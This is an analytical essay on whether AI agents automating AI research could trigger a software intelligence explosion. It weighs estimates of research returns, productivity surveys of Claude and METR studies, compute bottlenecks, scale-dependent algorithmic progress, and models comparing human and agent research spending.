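To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. The table shows what other gains would imply.

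| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of feedback if r = 1 | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 8-fold | 13% | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

If r is 1, a fourfold gain brings the feedback to little more than half the threshold strength. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, the same gain would put it just over the threshold.

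The 9 percent is more likely too high than too low as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably an overestimate. It also measures only output per person, while total research effort includes computing for experiments. If staff have a weight of one third in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, a fourfold gain per person raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. The calculation also takes the fourfold gain from one model, Mythos Preview, and the 16 points from another, Opus 4.8. In a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

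### Why the response may be rising

Research effort can grow much faster than average over part of the 16 points. If it doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but growth over the last four would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because recent generations of models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. One reason to expect this is that when AI does a share of research tasks at negligible cost, people can concentrate on the rest. Going from no automation to 10 percent raises their output by 11 percent, but going from 80 to 90 percent doubles it. So even if every ECI point automated the same share of tasks, each would raise output by more than the last, until AI reached tasks it couldn't do.

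After full automation, the response would depend on how many extra AI researchers one ECI point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues write it as

x = γ · S

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. The exponent γ is the percentage increase in the number of AI researchers that would help as much as a one percent increase in capability, which on their scale is a hundredth of an ECI point. Studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. S was probably tiny until coding agents became common, so better models added little to research effort. With r at 1, S would have to reach at least half for progress to accelerate, even at the top of the range for γ.

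These figures also provide a rough check on E = kA. Doubling A adds 4.5 ECI points, which would be equivalent to having 2 to 3.9 times as many AI researchers, so the usual assumption that doubling A doubles the AI workforce is at the bottom of the range. The threshold for r would be between about 0.5 and 1 if a fully automated company spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers, and between about 1 and 2 if it spent half the budget on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the estimates of γ are out of date and combine separate studies of different tasks and models.

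The response of research effort to gains in AI capability could rise steeply while AI takes over the last human tasks, then settle at a lower level. Someone who measured it during the steep rise would overestimate how long the acceleration could last.

### Trials and surveys of productivity

In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to METR (2026). The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The trial is now mainly a historical baseline, but the developers' error suggests that later surveys may also overstate how much time AI saves.

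METR began a second trial in August 2025. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of developers said they didn't submit some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and this problem gets worse as AI improves.

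Surveys can cover those tasks, but they rely on people guessing how they would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR attributes part of the gap to people taking on less important tasks that AI makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't need. Value is therefore a closer measure of research effort than speed is. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own gains.

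Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. That is a rise of 54 percent in the first year and 25 percent in the second. If the respondents are right and models keep improving at the same pace, research effort will respond less to gains in capability.

The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In an earlier survey, discussed by the forum user wunan, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median twofold gain. The increase from twofold to fourfold could reflect a rising response or just who answered,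 because the earlier survey had fewer than 20 participants. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

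Another approach is to infer AI's contribution from the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI.

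These findings may imply a larger gain in research effort than the doubling suggests. Historically, training compute has grown four to five times a year while algorithmic efficiency has tripled, so compute has contributed more than half of the growth in capability. If compute stayed on that trend, algorithms would have to improve more than three times as fast for overall progress to double. AI's 80 percent share of that speedup would by itself make them improve nearly three times as fast, and unless λ is above 1, research effort would have to grow by at least the same factor. But METR's estimate of the overall acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and AI would then speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

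All of these studies compare work done with AI to work done without it or in an earlier period. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability, which would measure x directly. For example, a company could give some researchers the newest model and others the previous one.

### Tests of research judgement

Much of the measured gain comes from writing code and running experiments. Full automation also requires research taste, which is the ability to judge which problems matter, which ideas will work and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic still considers research taste a human advantage.

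To compare AI models' choices of next step with researchers' choices, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed the models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the person had chosen better. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

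Anthropic acknowledges that the selection of moments favours the AI. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If the 64 and 20 percent win rates are accurate, AI would choose better than people overall only if more than two-thirds of human decisions were weak. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments stayed the same while the models improved.

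Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could tell which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with access to older papers, was right 77 percent of the time. Leading models without this training did little better than guessing.

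On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right, while panels of five experts, voting by majority, got 22. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have reached 27. With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the seven-pair gap, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. There is stronger evidence that the training worked, since it raised accuracy from about 51 to 77 percent on a much larger set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model, which chose correctly 77 percent of the time after training, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.

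Predicting which of two ideas will work better would save experiments. If a company can test only one idea from each pair, choosing at random finds the better one half the time, so choosing with 77 percent accuracy finds it about 1.5 times as often. Perfect accuracy would only double the rate, so larger gains would have to come from choosing among many ideas or proposing better ones. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished ideas, some of them from an AI system, so its judgement seems to extend beyond published work, though less reliably.

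### Narrow and broad capability

Yudkowsky notes that almost all measures of human cognitive ability correlate strongly, so an engineer who is exceptionally good at optimising code is likely to be above average at judging research ideas too. AI systems need not follow this pattern. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Yet the models rarely improved on researchers' good decisions.

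Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with economically valuable work in general. Only narrow capability has to rise for algorithmic progress to accelerate. A company could therefore see rapid gains in efficiency while its models made little progress on less well-defined work.

The same split can occur within research. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with tasks whose results are hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. If developers train models mainly on coding and mathematics, the ECI could rise by ten points while research judgement barely improves, and each point would add less to research effort than the last. Training aimed at AI research could instead raise research effort without much change in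 the index. The 15 percent threshold would stay the same in both cases, but measuring how research effort responds to the index in one generation of models would be a poor guide to the response in the next.

Uneven skill could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to reach a given capability, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 percent, so A rises 1.8-fold. A second tenfold gain raises A only to about twice its original level. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could therefore meet the three-factor condition for a few doublings of A, then fall below it once the easily checked improvements ran out.

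## Computing power that grew alongside the researchers

However capable an AI researcher becomes, it still needs computing power to test its ideas. In the years that the historical estimates cover, AI companies increased their computing power even faster than their staff, so some of the progress that forecasters credit to researchers came from the chips. After automation, better software could increase the number of AI researchers a thousandfold, while adding chips would still require new factories and power stations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing estimates of r are therefore too high for a world in which computing power grows slowly or not at all.

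### Dividing the estimates by three

A Cobb–Douglas function, which gives each input a constant share of costs, provides a simple estimate of the bias. Write C for experiment compute, L for research labour and α for computing's share of research spending:

E = C^α · L^(1−α)

After full automation with a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A and C doesn't grow. Effort is then proportional to A^(1−α), and progress accelerates only if

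(1 − α) · r > 1

Ho and Whitfill put α at about two thirds, so they divide their estimates by three. This lowers r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and from 0.96 to 0.32 for OpenAI's staff and computers. All their central estimates are then below the threshold. Only the very top of the 90 percent interval for language models, 3.2, stays above it.

Forethought's earlier halving of r for fixed hardware is the same correction with α set to one half. That would lower the central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.95, so the estimate would fall below the threshold whether α is one half or two thirds. It would stay above the threshold only if α were below 0.47.

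The reduction also reverses the forecast of a tenfold speedup in 17 months. If the exponents stay the same but α is two thirds, each doubling of A takes 46 percent longer than the last, instead of 24 percent less time.

Dividing by three isn't enough when the original estimate counted only people. OpenAI's computing grew faster than its staff, so an estimate based on staff growth alone attributes the gains from the extra computing to the staff. That method gives an r of 1.3, while the corresponding estimate with chips held fixed is 0.32, about a quarter as large. Tadepalli's main estimate also uses staff growth alone, and he says his model doesn't cover when a shortage of experiment compute could prevent an explosion.

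A completely fixed stock of chips is an extreme case, and Davidson and Houlden call it a conservative assumption in their own simulations. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If chips keep accumulating after automation, they supply both experiments and AI researchers. As long as (1 − α) · r is below 1, the growth rate of A then settles at

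g_A = r · g_C / (1 − (1 − α) · r)

where g_C is the growth rate of computing. The table converts this into the factor by which A would eventually grow each year, with α at two thirds. The factor has recently been about 3.

| r before the reduction | Chips fixed | Chips grow 30 percent a year | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Growth fades | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1.26 | Growth fades | 1.8 | 13 |
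| 1.89 | Growth fades | 3.8 | 450 |

Nobody has tested the Jones equation at anywhere near a factor of 450. Even if r is too low for a software intelligence explosion, progress could still be much faster than today's if chip production kept up, and slower if it didn't.

### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists often use a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which allows for a hard limit:

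E = [α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing, not the correlation between researchers' errors, which had the same symbol. A ρ of zero gives the Cobb–Douglas function. If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes. If it is negative, they are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other. Many studies report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

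To find the limit, set C and L to 1 today, so that E is also 1. Then keep C at 1 and let L grow without end. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

highest possible E = α^(1/ρ)

With equal shares and a ρ of −0.4, this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. The table shows the pace for other values, with equal shares and λ set to 1.

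| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on computing's share and on λ. When ρ is −0.4, raising computing's share from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8. Keeping the shares equal and setting λ to 0.6 also lowers it to 2.8.

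Epoch AI took the −0.4 from a study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated a σ of 0.7, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-only runaway before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but it could have been derived from the ceiling. Once extra labour has stopped helping, growth falls in proportion to A^(−β). It would return to today's pace after a 5.7-fold rise in A if β is 1, or a 32-fold rise if β is 0.5.

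### Evidence from four AI companies

A figure for factories may have little to do with AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore estimated σ for AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with figures for staff, wages, computing and the price of renting chips. A company that minimises its costs will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

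ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of computing)

For example, if the price of computing halves relative to wages and a company then doubles its computing per employee, σ is 1. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price would lead companies to use about six times as much computing per employee. Labour and computing would be strong substitutes, and there would be no ceiling.

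Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research requires experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced computing as the input with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

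The same history can support both answers. For example, wages might stay constant while the price of computing halves and both the largest training run and computing per researcher grow tenfold. Measured in units of computing, the price has halved and use per researcher has risen tenfold, which implies a σ of 3.3. But an experiment the size of the largest training run now costs five times as much, and each researcher still runs the same number of them, which implies a σ of zero.

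The difference determines whether an explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model. If σ is above 1, the usual condition, r > 1, applies. If σ is below 1, progress can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β implausible, because even a human workforce of constant size would then produce an explosion.

The second estimate is much weaker than its small standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data. Once the equation controls for training computing, research computing can't vary, and only the number of staff does. They acknowledge that this estimate "could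 be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

The ratio of experiment to training computing is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, which is nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ unless the ratio changed over the decade.

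The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal shares, it implies a ceiling of more than 300 times today's pace, so the result would differ little from Cobb–Douglas in practice until labour had grown enormously. They also point out that if the simple version were correct, controlling for training computing shouldn't have changed the estimate. The study is best read as showing that the result depends heavily on how large research experiments need to be, which its data can't determine.

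### Ways around the bottleneck

Forethought thinks that estimates from other industries exaggerate the bottleneck. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms also find methods that suit whichever input is plentiful, so ρ moves closer to zero. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but AI researchers could perhaps reorganise their work in days or weeks.

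There may also be several ways to improve AI, some of which need little computing power, such as better software around a model. If any one of these methods would be enough, the speed of progress would depend on the least constrained method, whereas the CES model assumes that the scarcest input limits research.

Forethought finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so its best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. This inference relies on intuitions about the maximum speedup, which ρ is supposed to predict, although conversations with AI researchers informed those intuitions. Forethought adds that the exact value within this range makes little difference early on. The table above suggests that it does make a difference, since a thousand times the labour raises the pace to 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

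The companies' budgets are stronger evidence against a very negative ρ. CES treats computing and labour symmetrically, so if ρ were −0.4, a shortage of labour would increasingly hold companies back as computing per researcher grew. After a 10,000-fold rise, computing's efficient share of spending would fall from a half to about 2 percent. Yet computing still takes more than half of OpenAI's research budget, even though it became far cheaper and more plentiful over the past decade. This doesn't refute the version in which experiments must keep up with training runs, because the number of large experiments hasn't grown in the same way.

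Better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper. A model of research at constant compute, posted online in 2026, lets progress raise the productivity of both inputs. Suppose a one percent rise in A increases the effective supply of experiments by a percent and the effective supply of AI labour by b percent. With Cobb–Douglas, progress accelerates if

r · [α · a + (1 − α) · b] > 1

The threefold reduction assumes that a is 0 and b is 1. If both are 1, the condition goes back to r > 1 and the bottleneck disappears. If r is 1.89 and b is 1, a has to exceed about 0.3 for the condition to hold. The model's author regards b as the most important unknown, because the historical record contains nothing comparable.

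However, experiments were also getting cheaper when people did the research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI measures computing by what the company spent, so it already includes any gain from cheaper experiments as slower growth in difficulty. Adding that gain separately would count it twice, as with better research tools. For this estimate, the Cobb–Douglas reduction to 0.32 holds for any value of a. Cheaper experiments matter more if the inputs are complements, because they raise the ceiling as A improves.

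Better algorithms don't give researchers more effective computing power if what counts is the number of experiments they can run near the size of the largest training run. Such algorithms make both the experiment and the training run more effective, so the ratio between them stays the same. Forethought replies that the world's computing supply has allowed fewer of these experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, but add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

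### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from using existing algorithms with more computing power. The reply from steady progress assumes that it came from new algorithms.

An earlier study estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less computing for the same performance in 2023 than in 2012. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time, then in combination. The separate gains multiplied together came to 21.7-fold over a pre-2017 design, but the actual gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding the improvements they couldn't test brought the total at small scale to less than 100-fold.

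They then trained models of various sizes using both the LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so there is no single number for how much more efficient it is.

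Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain in efficiency to the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7. Researchers working at small scale would have seen almost no benefit from that change, because the old and new rules for setting the balance agree there. All the other improvements they count multiply efficiency by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, roughly a millionth of the size, the total gain from the same decade of research might be only 20-fold.

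These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But the two changes still account for most of the gain even if the estimated difference in how the designs scale is off by a quarter in either direction.

Scale dependence undermines the measurement of A. If companies kept training the same type of transformer with ever more computing and nobody discovered anything, efficiency would still appear to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with each larger run. Compared with an earlier transformer, it wouldn't improve at all. The 63 percent would fall to zero as soon as the companies stopped buying chips.

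The effect on r could be large. Ho and Whitfill used a logarithmic growth rate of 1.1 a year for A, and growth of 63 percent a year is a logarithmic rate of 0.49. If the 1.1 included all of that 0.49, new algorithms would account for only 0.61, and OpenAI's r would be 0.53 instead of 0.96, before any reduction for experiment compute. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different methods. The threefold reduction adjusts the inputs to research and this correction adjusts its output, so both could apply.

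Discovering such algorithms may also require large scale. A change that looks minor or even harmful in a small experiment might be a major advance in a large one. This supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which experiments must grow along with training runs. It also weakens Forethought's reply, because measured progress could have stayed steady over the past decade even if the discovery of new algorithms had slowed.

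### How expected computing power steers research

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that these results show the standard model to be wrong. That model takes AI capability to be algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, T. An analyst can then divide capability by T, call the result A, and assume that A would keep rising if T stopped. As an extreme alternative, they propose

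capability = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms (A) help only while there is enough computing (T) to use them. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing. As long as T stays ahead of A, the record looks like steady algorithmic progress, with no sign of the limit. A million AI researchers could then develop algorithms that need more chips than anyone has.

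But Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation that leads to a more optimistic forecast. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they knew computing power was growing. A company that expected to have ten times as many chips in two years had little reason to spend those years perfecting methods for its current stock. If it expected its stock to stay the same, it would look for methods that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors choose what to research based on what they expect to be cheap or plentiful.

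Of the ways the historical estimates might fail, this one is closest to Lucas's argument. Research managers choose a direction based on the computing power they expect, and a fixed stock of chips changes their expectations. The scale dependence in the data would then partly reflect a policy of rapid expansion, much as the slope of the Phillips curve reflected past inflation. An analyst who treated that dependence as a permanent property of algorithms would underestimate progress at fixed compute.

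The size of the effect depends on how well the methods researchers passed up would have worked. Suppose a team can improve efficiency by 50 percent a year with methods that need growing compute, or by 30 percent with methods that don't. While compute is growing, the team puts nine tenths of its effort into the first kind, so the second kind yields only about 3 percent a year. If compute stops growing, the team switches to the second kind and achieves 30 percent. This is ten times the earlier gain from those methods, but still less than the 50 percent that made the first kind the better choice.

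If managers generally chose well, the same logic implies that progress at fixed compute should fall roughly between the recorded gains at small scale and those at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2012 to 2023 imply gains of about 1.3-fold a year at small scale and 2.1-fold at the frontier. With the same research effort, an r based on the lower rate would be a little over a third of one based on the higher rate. The argument therefore offsets some of the reduction in r from scale dependence, but probably not all of it. AI researchers would also still need a supply of experiments.

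The transformer fits the argument only partly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017, so researchers had ample reason to adopt it even if they expected no more chips. The better balance between model size and training text is a clearer case, because it mattered mostly to people planning much larger models, but it was the smaller of the two gains.

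### What would settle the question

To measure how well labour can replace computing, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. As a cheaper option, they propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to give useful answers. With equal shares and λ at 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace. The two separate speedups multiply to 2 if ρ is 0 and to 1.91 if ρ is −0.4, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these. With hundredfold increases, the product would be 100 if ρ is 0 and only 15 if ρ is −0.4, so the question should be about much larger changes.

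Testing the directed-search argument requires a different experiment. One group of teams would seek the best result on a fixed computing budget, and another would develop methods for a budget that grows tenfold every year. An independent group would then test both sets of methods at several scales. If the first group made much faster progress at its fixed budget than the second group did at the same scale, the scale dependence in past data would be due in large part to researchers' choices. If both groups kept finding methods that worked well only in large runs, the dependence would look more like a property of the algorithms. The experiment would have to run long enough for the first group to exhaust the easy gains that earlier researchers had neglected, because those gains could produce a brief burst of progress.

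A rougher comparison is possible between existing developers. Academic laboratories have long worked with small budgets, so analysts could check whether, for the same effort, these laboratories improve efficiency at those budgets faster than large companies do. But the laboratories also borrow ideas from the companies, which would make their own research look more productive than it was.

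## Experiments that measure returns with AI agents as the researchers

The most direct way to test whether an r estimated from human research applies to AI is to give people and AI agents the same research problem and compare how their progress rises with spending. If the two curves had the same shape, the human estimate might well hold for agents. In most comparisons so far, the shapes differ because agents make progress cheaply at first but slow down much sooner than people do.

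RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, gave agents and human experts seven automatically scored problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Agents have since improved greatly at tasks like these. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, sped up training code 52-fold. But benchmark problems usually have plenty of easy improvements left, so a high score doesn't show that agents can improve software that experts have already spent years optimising.

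### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

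To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 percent of the training time, or 14 hours for each percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code, then raised those estimates by 58 percent to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1 percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost may be much higher, because the estimate omits the roughly 500 additional hours one contributor spent thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, as well as the research behind methods that contributors borrowed from papers.

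METR then ran six models once each, starting from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. The agents could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips for experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent. At $2,500 per 1 percent, people would have achieved a 4 percent speedup with $10,000.

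The horizons depend heavily on the human cost, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs. But cheaper experiments wouldn't lengthen the horizon much. If Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5 percent gain at no cost and then stopped, its horizon would still be only $3,750, because people would charge that much for the same gain.

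The newer models' curves never flattened completely, but each further gain of roughly the same size cost about twice as much as the one before. Each model was run only once, so it's hard to know how much of any curve was luck.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to judge what the two best agents found. The maintainer would accept about 70 percent of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which the agent found by timing its training steps. Most of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models. Counting only the acceptable changes, Opus 4.8's gain would be about 0.9 percent, worth $2,250 of human work.

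People's returns on the same problem looked very different. The labour cost of a 1 percent speedup stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of hours are rough. Early in the contest, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1 percent speedup cost only about $200. Still, an r fitted to the recent human record would be very high, and it would not have predicted that the agents would nearly stall after a 1.5 percent gain.

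### The apple-picking model

A simple model produces curves like these. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples with the help of a robot that is fast but short. The robot strips the low branches quickly and can't reach the rest, however long it works. Their main equation is

share of ideas left = h · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−p·x)

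Here h is the agents' reach, the share of ideas they can find. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, but it is unrelated to the parallel exponent.) Spending is x on people and y on agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents, respectively, find the ideas within their reach. The first term covers the ideas that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the ideas. For every $1,000 spent, people find about 1 percent of all the remaining ideas, and agents find about 18 percent of the remaining ideas they can reach (p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, with spending in thousands of dollars). The table shows how much each would find working alone.

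| Spending | Ideas found by people | Ideas found by agents |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4.9% | 19.0% |
| $10,000 | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| $20,000 | 18.1% | 29.5% |
| $36,000 | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| $100,000 | 63.2% | 30.0% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is just under $36,000. A sensible company would switch to people long before then, when another dollar on people finds as much as another dollar on agents:

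y = (1/q) · ln[h(q − p) / ((1 − h)p)]

The agents find 26 percent of the ideas for about $10,500, but spending the same amount again would find only another 3 percent. So if one run of an agent does a week of human-equivalent work, a second run won't bring the total to two weeks.

Once the agents have finished, people still find the same fraction of what remains for each dollar spent on them. The agents therefore cause a one-time jump in progress and leave its later rate unchanged. A more capable model causes another jump. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother, because companies release new models often, people also use agents as assistants, and human discoveries create new work for agents.

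Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate the value of agents in March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional effort. METR's figure of $3,300 is equivalent to only about 22 hours. The speedrun's starting point may explain part of the gap, because some earlier records already included improvements made by AI.

### What limited reach does to r

Cunningham and Shetty connect their model to the Jones equation by defining A in terms of the ideas left:

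A = [ln(1 / share of ideas left)]^(1/β)

With people alone this is (p·x)^(1/β), so each doubling of spending multiplies A by the same factor. If λ is 1, r is 1/β, as in the standard model. With agents alone, the share of ideas left can't fall below 1 − h, so A has a ceiling.

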